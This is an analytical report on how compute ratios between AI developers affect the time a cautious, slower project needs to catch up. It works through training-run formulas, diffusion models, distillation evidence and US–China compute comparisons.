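# Compute ratios and the time a lagging safety-focused AI project needs to catch up

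## Two AI projects with unequal computing power

Building and running advanced AI takes a lot of computing power, or *compute*. Competing projects have very different amounts of it, and forecasters use the ratio between them to estimate how quickly a project that has fallen behind could catch up. The estimate matters most when the projects also differ in caution. In September 2026 several technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for *pacing*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as deliberately running research on the most advanced AI below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. A project that does this gives up speed for safety, and its rivals may not do the same.

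In a simple case, a less careful project has the stronger model, and a careful project has a fifth as much compute. How long will the careful project take to get an equal model, and how many copies of that model can it then run?

If the two models cost the same to run and both projects set aside the same share of their chips for running them, the careful project can run a fifth as many copies as the leader. The time it needs to catch up is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what each project does with its chips, whether the leader keeps advancing, and how much the careful project can learn from the leader's work.

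Most published estimates cover the opposite case, in which the careful side leads. The leader is usually the United States, and the estimates are of how long it could slow down before China caught up. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts US compute at about seven times China's, and Parrack puts it at nine times. The same mathematics applies to both cases, but the answers can differ a good deal because in those estimates the side that slows down also has more chips.

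### Compute and its three uses

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), describes compute as specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. A project can use compute for capability research, safety research or serving users.

Capability research aims to produce stronger models. It centers on the *training run*, a long computation in which chips adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until the model performs well. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) also counts as capabilities work the experiments that improve algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of data, and the running of a company's own AI models to support this work. *Research compute* covers all of these activities, and *training compute* is the part used for training runs. A project can have enough chips for one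 large training run but too few for the hundreds of experiments that would show how best to conduct it.

Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. Serving users means running finished models, which engineers call *inference*, to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. *Deployment compute* includes the computing power used to serve users and to run finished models for a project's own purposes, such as defending its computer systems.

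AI projects divide their compute differently. Gan's reference company puts 50 per cent into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure allocates 64 per cent to capabilities work and 19 per cent to customers. Both splits are illustrative, but Anthropic's reported spending is closer to the second. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

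A careful project with a fifth of its rival's total compute can have more or less than a fifth of its rival's research compute, depending on the share each uses for capability research. Suppose the less careful project has 100 units and uses 50 for capability research, while the careful project has 20 units. If the careful project uses 15 for capability research, it has 30 per cent of its rival's research compute. If it uses only 5 and puts the rest into safety and customers, it has 10 per cent. A *compute ratio*, one project's compute divided by the other's, is therefore of little use unless one knows which kind of compute it compares and on what date.

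The shares can also change quickly, because training and running a model involve largely the same arithmetic, and the same chips can mostly do either. In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the phrase to support a scenario in which chips move to customers as soon as capability research ends. Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. A large training run needs many chips with very fast connections between them, whereas scattered data centres can serve customers, so a project can convert a training cluster to serving customers more easily than the reverse.

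A shortage of chips hurts deployment more visibly than it hurts any single training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment, because a manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product but cannot make many of them or reach much of the market. In the case above, the careful project might match its rival's best model by giving most of its chips to one run. It would have few left for customers during the run, and afterwards it would still have only a fifth of its rival's chips to run copies on.

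### A fixed target and a moving one

Chips alone do not determine how good a model comes out of a training run, because methods improve. *Software efficiency* is how much capability a unit of compute buys with the methods of the day, and *effective compute* is compute weighted by the software efficiency at the time a project spent it. In a long report on the speed of AI progress, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote this as a product:

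effective compute = software × physical compute

Its example is that one arithmetic operation with the methods of 2025 may be worth ten with the methods of 2020.

This definition allows a rough first estimate of how long the careful project needs to catch up. Suppose its rival trained the stronger model with 100 units of compute, and the careful project can use 20 units for its own run. To reach the same effective compute, it needs methods five times as efficient as its rival's. Open Philanthropy took software efficiency to be doubling roughly once a year. A fivefold gain takes about 2.3 doublings, so the wait is about 2.3 years, or 28 months. But the careful project also buys chips in the meantime. Gan assumes that a project's compute doubles every six months. With software, that makes three doublings a year, and the wait falls to 2.3 ÷ 3 years, or a little over nine months.

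Nine months is the time the careful project needs to reach the level its rival had on a fixed date. If both projects' compute and methods improve at the same rates, the ratio stays at five to one, and after nine months the careful project only reaches the level its rival had nine months earlier. This can continue indefinitely, with the careful project improving quickly but never catching up. To close the gap, it has to increase its effective compute faster than its rival does, by buying chips at a higher rate, using more of them for training or finding better methods, or the rival has to slow down.

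This calculation is crude. In particular, it assumes both projects have the same methods at the same time, but a project with much less research compute runs fewer experiments and will probably discover less on its own. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether it can borrow the methods it doesn't discover.

### Two ways of being behind

The careful project may always have been behind, because it started later or could never afford as many chips. Or it may have led, then slowed down for safety and fallen behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the second case. A leader begins six months ahead, then cuts capability research to 0.5 per cent of its compute and puts 25 per cent into safety research. The follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

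A project that lost its lead in this way still has its chips, including a large reserve outside capability research. If it also has more chips than its rival, it may be able to recover. Parrack argues that the United States could use some of its lead for safety and security and then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on the same possibility when it argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

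A project that was always behind has much less spare compute to draw on. If it divides its chips as in Gan's reference case and then moves all those serving customers to capability research, that research rises from 50 to 95 per cent of its compute. The project loses all its revenue from customers and less than doubles its capability research, while its rival has five times as much compute.

### Lag, capability gap and catch-up time

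People describe the gap between two projects with three quantities that behave differently: how many months the follower is behind, how many points it trails by on a capability scale, and how long it would need to catch up.

The *lag* is the time since the leader had the capability the follower has now. The *capability gap* is the distance between the two projects' best models on some scale of capability. A constant lag can correspond to very different gaps. Gan's scenario gives a small example from a *takeoff*, a period in which AI does most AI research and progress speeds up. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. The table compares that leader with a hypothetical follower who stays exactly six months behind. The values for month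 12 come from solving Gan's equation for the leader's progress.

| Month | Leader's capability | Capability six months earlier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.058 | 0.058 |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.195 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.294 | 0.706 |

The lag is six months in every row, but the gap at the end is twelve times the gap at the start. The leader takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and covers the other half of the scale in the last three months. These figures depend on assumptions about how strongly better models speed up research, which nobody has measured for a takeoff, but the distinction between the lag and the gap holds wherever progress is uneven.

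*Catch-up time* is how long the follower needs to reach a stated level, either the leader's level at a fixed date or the level of a leader that is still advancing. It can differ from the lag. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. According to the paper, this is because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would cut off new supplies of both.

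A joint pause affects the three quantities differently. If both projects stop capability research for a year, the gap between them stays the same, but a lag of six months becomes a lag of eighteen. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that resumed its research at the end of the year would need less time to close the gap than it would have needed at the start.

### Why the estimate matters

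A careful project needs to know how long it can delay before a rival catches up. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that pauses while the others continue "could lose years of work and its place at the frontier" without making the world safer. The AI Futures Project estimates the catch-up time at a year. Gan uses that year as a limit on delay, so a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed may last up to 30, with no milestone more than 12 months late. A catch-up time of four months would remove most of this room for delay. Gan's papers work out the consequences of the one-year estimate but add no evidence that it is right.

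Catch-up time also determines whether a careful project could respond to a dangerous system in time. Suppose two rivals have agreed to pause and the one behind secretly resumes. The total time the other needs to detect the breach and restart its own research must be shorter than the cheater's catch-up time. In Gan's scenario, inspectors who need ten months to detect a breach are fast enough if the cheater needs twelve months to catch up, but too slow if it needs 8.6. A careful project that is already behind would have to defend itself with weaker models than its rival's until it catches up.

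Forecasters draw different conclusions from the same compute ratio, and most hold one of four views. Some, including Parrack, think a project with enough compute can recover from a lag, because more chips let it run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Others put more weight on *diffusion*, the follower's gain from the leader's work through papers, hiring, imitation, training on its outputs or theft. They expect knowledge that could "spill over", in the words of the research group Epoch AI, to keep compute-poor projects close behind. A third group, which expects AI to take over AI research soon, replies that even a short lag could then be decisive, because the leader's progress would accelerate while the follower was still months from the same stage. The fourth view is that the lag matters less than the number of AI systems each side can put to work, which "hinges directly on"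 compute, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*.

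## The view that enough compute makes a lag recoverable

Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, starts from America's lead over China of a few months in AI research (Freedom Frequency puts it at six to nine) and several years in compute. Parrack considers the compute lead America's "real advantage". A rival can wipe out much of the research lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters, copying secret algorithms or training on the model's outputs, and Parrack thinks American companies are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state. The compute lead is harder to erase because a rival cannot copy a data centre full of chips in the same way.

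More chips also make research faster, though less than proportionally. Parrack suggests that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart may do research about 1.9 times as fast. The United States would still have its compute advantage after a slowdown. It could then use twice as much compute as China for research, widening its lead again rather than only matching China's research speed, and use the rest for safety. With nine times China's total compute, this research would take at most two-ninths of the American total, even if China used all its chips for research.

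The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar comparison between a tenfold compute advantage and the effect of concrete safety demands, which it estimates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. But it considers safety rules for projects running at close to full speed. Parrack's argument covers a deliberate slowdown, which sets a project back much further and requires a way to catch up.

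Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also treats compute as the main advantage. But Anthropic wants the United States to extend its lead, while Parrack asks whether the country can spare some of it. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from using the outputs of American models to copy them. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

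Anthropic expects a lead in compute to last because better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need chips. A project with more chips finds more improvements, and each improvement lets its chips do more. As AI models do more of the research, the effect should strengthen. The history of the field gives this some support. Epoch AI points out that companies with plenty of compute, OpenAI and Google, developed modern language models, scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs, so they help the project with more compute most.

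China would also find it hard to close the gap in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. The most advanced chips require a lithography machine that only one company, in the Netherlands, has managed to build. The AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* forecasts that 2027 and 2028 will be the crucial years for AI and that China's leading chipmaker will still be catching up then.

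Anthropic's estimate of 12 to 24 months is weaker evidence, because the paper does not calculate it from a compute ratio and the company competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants to restrict. The paper also reports that Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones with far less compute, which it attributes to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and training on the outputs of American models. If so, a large compute ratio gives a long lead only if those practices are stopped.

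### Repeating the leader's training run

Neither Parrack's argument nor Anthropic's includes an estimate of how long a project with a given share of its rival's compute would need to catch up. The simplest estimate is the time the project would need to repeat the leader's training run. The following calculation is original to this report.

Let T be the length of the leader's run, and let r be the compute the follower can put into its own run, divided by the compute the leader put into its run over the same length of time. If methods do not improve, the follower needs

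catch-up time = T ÷ r

With a fifth of the chips, a four-month run takes 20 months. But methods will improve during those 20 months. Suppose software efficiency grows at a continuous rate s, and each improvement helps only the compute spent after it appears. Training done t years after the start then counts for e^(st) times as much as training done on the first day. Added up over the whole run, the follower's effective compute after t years is r(e^(st) − 1)/s. The leader's run amounts to T in the same units. The two are equal when

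catch-up time = (1/s) × ln(1 + sT/r)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

A four-month run is realistic. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, gw (2026) reports outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of software progress, ranging from a little under threefold to about fourfold a year. All three exceed the yearly doubling that Open Philanthropy used. At threefold a year, s is ln 3, or about 1.10.

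| Follower's training compute, relative to the leader's | No software progress | Software improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 months | 6.0 months |
| One fifth | 20 months | 11.4 months |
| One tenth | 40 months | 16.8 months |

Software progress helps the project with the least compute most, because its run lasts longest and most of its training happens after methods have improved. A project with a tenth of the compute needs five times as long as one with half if there is no software progress, but less than three times as long if there is.

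These figures assume that the follower starts with the methods the leader used, has a constant amount of compute, can add every improvement in the middle of its run and makes no mistakes. They also assume that its target is the model the leader has already finished. Epoch AI puts software progress at between twofold and sixfold a year, and over that range the catch-up time for a project with a fifth of the compute only varies from 13.3 to 9.3 months.

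### When it is better to wait

If a project cannot add new methods to a training run after starting it, there is a limit to how long the run is worth making. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) derived this limit in *The longest training run* for a developer that wants the best model it can get by a deadline. Starting later leaves less time to train but gives the developer better chips and algorithms. If these together improve at a rate g, a run of length L that ends on the deadline yields effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. A developer that trains for longer than this will lose to a competitor with the same budget that starts later and finishes on the same day.

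Epoch AI has since updated the numbers. With software improving threefold and hardware giving 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year, the best length for a run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Runs longer than about nine months are therefore wasteful.

The 20-month run in the table is far beyond this limit. If only software improves, and it improves threefold a year, the best run length is 1/s, or 10.9 months. A project with a fifth of the leader's compute should then wait 6.6 months, adopt the methods available by then and train for 10.9 months. It finishes after 17.5 months instead of 20. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute should wait 14.2 months, and it finishes after 25.1 months instead of 40. With half the leader's compute, the run takes only eight months, so the project should start at once.

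Only the final run has to wait. A careful project could use its chips for safety research during those 6.6 months and still finish on the same date, as long as the better methods become available without its help. If it has to discover them itself, it needs the chips for experiments.

How much a project gains by waiting depends on what it can change during a run. A comment under *The longest training run* on LessWrong argues that a run in progress can benefit from new hardware and software nearly as much as a new run can, and that new runs gain most from major changes to model architecture or training data. If that is right, a project with a fifth of the compute would need 11.4 to 17.5 months, depending on which kind of improvement arrives.

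Renting chips could shorten the wait. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer who rents has a strong incentive to hold off as long as possible, then train briefly on many more chips. The project's compute could temporarily be well above a fifth of its rival's. But this works only when the run needs a small part of the capacity available for rent, and the largest runs may need too much.

### Experiments, failed runs and the recipe

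The repeated-run formula includes only the final run, but most research compute is used for other work. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need their own experiments despite whatever they learn from the leaders. If a careful project could put a fifth of the leader's compute into its run, but has to use half of its chips for experiments throughout, its ratio falls to a tenth and its catch-up time rises from 11.4 to 16.8 months.

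Runs also fail. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's log of training its OPT model, in which hardware faults interrupted training at least every day or two. But a failed run can delay catching up by less time than the run took. If the project with a fifth of the compute has to start again from scratch after six months, it catches up after 13.9 months, only 2.5 months later than it would have otherwise, because the training it lost used the oldest methods. This assumes that the project finds out what went wrong. According to gw, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. A two-year delay is longer than any catch-up time in the table's last column.

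The assumption that the follower knows the leader's recipe is harder to defend, because companies keep their best methods secret. If the careful project's methods are always six months behind, each unit of its compute does 58 per cent as much as the leader's, and with a fifth of the leader's compute it needs 15.6 months instead of 11.4. Even a project that learned the recipe on the day of a rival's release would have to carry out the training run, which Epoch AI estimates takes about three months. The leader would move further ahead during that time.

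Software does not improve at a steady rate either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so software progress has not necessarily sped up sevenfold. As a default explanation, not an established fact, gw suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. A follower trying to repeat OpenAI's work would have had little new progress to match in 2025 but would have fallen behind quickly in 2026.

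### When the careful project has more compute

All these times are for reaching a model that the leader has already finished. Suppose instead that the leader keeps training that model with the same chips and the same improving methods. Over t years it adds (e^(st) − 1)/s to its total, and the follower accumulates r times that amount. The follower draws level after

catch-up time = (1/s) × ln(1 + sT/(r − 1))

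The only change is that r − 1 replaces r. The follower gains on a moving leader only with the compute it has beyond the leader's, so with equal compute or less, it never catches up. A project with 1.2 times its rival's compute needs 11.4 months to overtake a moving rival, the same time a project with a fifth of its rival's compute needs to reach a fixed target.

Parrack relies on the careful side having more compute. But a project that has slowed down has also run fewer experiments, so its methods may be out of date. The table gives catch-up times for a project with equally good methods and for one whose methods stay six months behind. These times again assume that software improves threefold a year, and that the rival's finished run took four months.

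| Careful project's training compute, relative to its rival's | Equal methods | Methods six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 11.4 months | Never |
| 1.5 times | 6.0 months | Never |
| 2 times | 3.4 months | 13.3 months |
| 3.5 times | 1.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 9 times | 0.5 months | 0.9 months |

Six months of software progress is equivalent to about 1.73 times as much compute, so a project whose methods are six months behind its rival's needs more than 1.73 times the rival's compute to gain on it at all. Just above that level, small differences in compute or methods change the catch-up time by many months. At 3.5 times, Parrack's figure for one American company against a Chinese counterpart, the project recovers within a few months either way. The times in the last row are too short to take literally, because extra chips do little to reduce the time needed to prepare and test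 a model. At nine to one, though, compute would no longer limit the careful project.

Parrack's option of spending twice as much as China on research corresponds to the row for two times, if both sides put the same share of their research compute into training runs. That would allow a quick recovery if American methods had kept pace with China's during the slowdown. If they had fallen six months behind, recovery would take more than a year, and the United States would do better to use more of its compute for research until it had caught up. A careful project with a large reserve of chips can therefore recover more easily from a lag in finished models than from a lag in methods. During a slowdown, it has good reason to keep researching how to train the next model, even if it delays the training.

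Parrack lists three ways the argument could fail: export controls might break down during the slowdown, the United States might lose its lead by accident, or China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. The table is relevant to all three. A breakdown of export controls would move the United States up the table, towards the rows where recovery is slow or impossible. The United States could recover from an accidental loss of its lead with a compute ratio of 3.5 to one, but perhaps not with 1.5 to one.

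Pooling China's compute in one project would have a similar effect, even if China gained no chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one developer enough compute to match American capabilities. It judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, and might keep pace for a while as those runs grew to several hundred thousand. It projects that a single leading model will need millions by 2030. If an American company with a fifth of American compute faced one project with all of China's, its compute advantage would be 1.8 to one, rather than the national nine to one. The company would need about four months to overtake the Chinese project if their methods were equal, and more than two years if its own methods were six months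 behind.

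## The view that followers advance mainly on what the leader discovers

The time a follower needs to repeat a training run depends heavily on how soon it learns the leader's methods. Some writers think access to these methods matters more than chips. mtslive's short essay *America First* argues that if Chinese progress is "indexed to US progress", slowing American companies might slow everyone, even without a treaty. The AI Futures Project makes the same assumption when it argues that an American halt would slow China down.

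If this view is right, a careful project that is behind might stay close to a rival with far more chips. But it would have trouble passing that rival, because the closer it came, the less it would have left to learn from it. Gan built a small model of a follower that can quantify both effects.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

Gan's follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed a, whatever the leader does. Diffusion also closes a fixed share d of the capability gap each month. If the gap is G,

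follower's speed = a + d × G

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The follower keeps closing it, but diffusion weakens as the gap narrows, and towards the end the follower's own research does almost all the work. Solving the equation gives

catch-up time = (1/d) × ln(1 + u), where u = d × G₀ ÷ a

Here u compares diffusion with own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader until then, its lag was G₀ ÷ (a + d × G₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

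catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

With hardly any diffusion, the ratio is close to 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in about six months. The ratio rises with u and has no upper limit.

If capability is measured in months of progress at the leader's normal speed, the leader's speed is 1 and a follower six months behind faces a gap of 6. If that follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, u has to be 3.9, which makes d about 0.13 and a about 0.20. On the day of the halt, the follower is still moving as fast as the leader was, but four-fifths of its speed comes from diffusion. The gap falls to 3.5 after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.7 after nine. When the follower catches up, it is moving at a fifth of the leader's old speed.

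Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments about America and China, not from measurements. Six months is the middle of the project's range of four to eight. In Gan's full version, compute grows and better models speed up research while the follower is catching up. Under those conditions, the two judgments imply that diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month.

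The 81 per cent is derived entirely from the two judgments, so it is not evidence that followers depend on leaders. It is also sensitive to those judgments. With the catch-up time kept at a year, Gan's simpler constant-speed formula gives a diffusion share of 94 per cent for a lag of four months and 58 per cent for a lag of eight. The AI Futures Project gives no calculation for the one-year catch-up time.

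### A leader that keeps going

A less careful project that is ahead has little reason to halt. If it advances at a steady speed v, the gap moves towards

(v − a) ÷ d

If v is greater than a, the follower never catches up. Its lag settles where diffusion exactly offsets its slower research. With the numbers above, that lag is 0.80 ÷ 0.13, or about six months, the same as its starting lag.

More chips would shorten the follower's lag only slightly. Gan assumes a *research elasticity* of 0.5, which means that research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Doubling the follower's compute then makes its own research 1.41 times as fast and cuts the standing lag from 6 months to 5.4. Halving its compute raises the lag to 6.4 months. To catch up, the follower would have to do research five times as fast as before, which would take about 24 times as much compute.

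The same formula implies, less believably, that a follower with no research of its own would stay only 7.5 months behind the leader forever, because diffusion in Gan's model uses none of the follower's compute. A real project has to run the training that turns borrowed methods into a model, and a project with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need 16.8 months to repeat a four-month run even if it knew the recipe. The rate of diffusion must therefore depend partly on the follower's chips, and doubling them would probably cut the lag to less than 5.4 months.

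The follower reaches the leader's present level in six months if the leader keeps advancing, because the gap stays wide and diffusion stays strong, but takes 12 months if the leader halts. So a careful project could match today's best model sooner if its rival keeps advancing, though by then the rival would have a better one.

When the careful project is the leader, the formula implies that if the leader's speed drops below a, the follower eventually overtakes it. In Gan's full version, the careful leader has to keep at least 0.86 per cent of its compute on capability research, which is why the leader that cut this to 0.5 per cent lost its place after about 20 months. A leader that slows down but stays above the threshold remains ahead, but by less. At half speed, in the constant-speed case, its lead shrinks towards 2.2 months of full-speed progress, and the follower's catch-up time drops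 from 12 months to about 6.8.

### Testing the numbers against compute

In Gan's full version, the follower's own research runs at 0.131 times the pace the leader would manage on the same date with equally good models. With an elasticity of 0.5, the follower does research as if it had 0.131 squared, or 1.7 per cent, of the leader's research compute.

That is far below the national ratios of one seventh and one ninth that Freedom Frequency and Parrack give for China. Individual companies come closer to it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (the Zhipu AI of the previous section), reported $141 million and $216 million for 12-month periods ending in 2025, which are one thirty-fifth and one twenty-third of OpenAI's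 figure. But a catch-up time of one year for China as a whole should reflect its strongest developers, and it is hard to see why they would do research as if they had less compute than either of these companies.

Two explanations could reconcile the figures. If research speed rose almost in proportion to compute, with an elasticity of about 0.93, a follower with a ninth of the compute would do research at 0.13 of the leader's speed. Alternatively, Chinese companies may get less original research out of each chip because they have organised themselves to follow. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, argues that China pursues fast following as a deliberate strategy, and that switching to leading would be difficult, expensive and slow even if America paused. This is a reason to expect slow progress at first, but a weaker reason to expect it for a whole year, since Chinese companies would have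 a strong incentive to reorganise once the leader halted.

Alternatively, a year may be too long. The table gives catch-up times for followers that start six months behind a leader that then halts. Most rows are Gan's, and the rows for ratios of one ninth and one fifth come from solving the same equations. The compute column assumes an elasticity of 0.5.

| Follower's research compute, relative to the leader's | Own research speed, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
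|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 7.5% | 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 11% (one ninth) | 0.33 | 53% | 8.4 months |
| 18% | 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 20% (one fifth) | 0.45 | 37% | 7.4 months |
| 50% | 0.71 | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% | 1.00 | None | 4.4 months |

Except in the last row, Gan keeps both the lag and the follower's initial speed fixed, so a follower with more compute must be learning less from the leader. Moving down the table therefore doesn't show the effect of buying more chips. At Parrack's ratio of nine to one, the catch-up time is between eight and nine months, and diffusion supplies about half of the follower's progress instead of four-fifths. All these times are for a halt that begins today, and a joint pause beforehand would shorten them.

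By this estimate, a careful project with a fifth of its rival's research compute would need 7.4 months to catch up, compared with 11.4 months to repeat the rival's training run. Gan's follower already has a model only six months behind the leader's and has been improving as fast as the leader, while the repeated run starts from scratch.

The choice of calibration matters most for a careful project that loses its lead and wants it back. Gan describes a leader that pauses for 36 months during a takeoff while the follower secretly continues. With a fifty-eighth of the leader's research compute, the follower passes the leader after 12 months, but then slows down because it has nobody to learn from. When the leader resumes with its much larger stock of chips, it still completes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. If the follower instead has a ninth of the leader's research compute, then under the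 same equations it passes the leader after 8.4 months and completes the takeoff at about month 34, before the leader resumes. Gan's scenario therefore supports Parrack's view that compute makes a lag recoverable less strongly than it first appears to.

### Experiments a follower could skip

The 81 per cent figure is really an assumption, so the case for diffusion has to rest on other evidence, such as how followers spend their compute. If followers can learn from the leader which ideas work, they should need fewer experiments and have more compute left for final training runs.

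Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took only 9.6 per cent of its research compute spending in 2024. The rest went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models. A follower with a ninth of OpenAI's budget and no need to explore could therefore spend slightly more on final runs than OpenAI did. If a run takes four months and software improves threefold a year, as the previous section assumed, the follower would match OpenAI's model in three months. It would need 15.9 months if it divided its budget as OpenAI did.

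MiniMax spent 22.6 per cent of its research compute budget on final runs, and Z.ai spent 12.3 per cent. Denain and Wu took the total spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the computation each published model required. A project with a ninth of OpenAI's budget would take 9.6 months to catch up if it divided its spending as MiniMax did, and 13.9 months if it did so as Z.ai did.

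Even MiniMax's higher share is doubtful evidence of diffusion. About 40 per cent of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, though that figure is too low because the total still includes research on video. The shares also measure spending, and final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Denain and Wu call the evidence on catching up inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

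A much larger sample suggests that borrowed methods help a follower more in reaching a fixed level of performance than in catching up with an advancing frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates the effect of compute from the effects of the developer and of the release date, which captures progress all developers share. At the frontier, training compute grew about 5,000-fold and accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance, while shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

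Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold. A careful project that aims only to reach last year's level can therefore expect others' discoveries to help it a good deal, but it will struggle to match a leader whose compute keeps growing.

Mertens and colleagues also found that some knowledge stays with the developer that has it. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, mostly with smaller models. Such differences should not last if knowledge spread quickly and completely. However, the study cannot show how much of any developer's advantage came from a rival, because its measure of company-specific technology also includes the use of other models as teachers.

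Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that developers improve most in the categories where they lag behind competitors, which fits diffusion better. But the same pattern would also appear if early gains in any category were easier than later ones, which is how their own theory explains convergence. A developer that is weak at mathematics, for example, may have more easy improvements left to make there.

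### Training on the leader's outputs

The most direct form of diffusion is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This kind of diffusion can evidently begin within a day of a release, before anyone has reconstructed the leader's methods.

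It is less clear how much distillation contributes. Anthropic maintains that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it does not say how much, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Epoch AI concluded from patchy evidence that distillation might make a developer's compute go several times further, though probably not ten times. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of the process used to train it. The gains can be much larger on a single mathematics test, which is a reason to distrust estimates based on one benchmark.

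Lambert is more sceptical in *How distillation is used today*. Developers mainly use a rival's outputs to give a model its first examples of how to reason or work in a new field. A long process of further training follows, much of it *reinforcement learning*, in which the model improves by trial and error. Lambert argues that distillation matters less as that stage has grown. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and developers of open models have had trouble using it as one.

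The disagreement extends to individual models. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model. thezvi thinks Moonshot distilled it largely from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have had any effect. The researcher Gavin Leech guessed that distillation from Claude explained 15 per cent of K3's unusually large gains on benchmarks. His guess covers only one channel and only the unusual part of the gains, so it does not contradict an 81 per cent share for diffusion as a whole. mtslive suggests measuring what proportion of each foreign release derives from American models, which nobody seems to have done.

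### What a careful project would give up

Most of these cases involve followers that copy the leader by any means available. A careful project would presumably not open thousands of fraudulent accounts or steal a rival's model, and it might respect terms of service that its competitors ignore. Suppose distillation lets a follower get three times as much from its training compute, a low reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold". A follower with a fifth of the leader's training compute could then repeat the leader's run in 5.2 months. A careful project with the same chips would need 11.4 months if it refused to distill.

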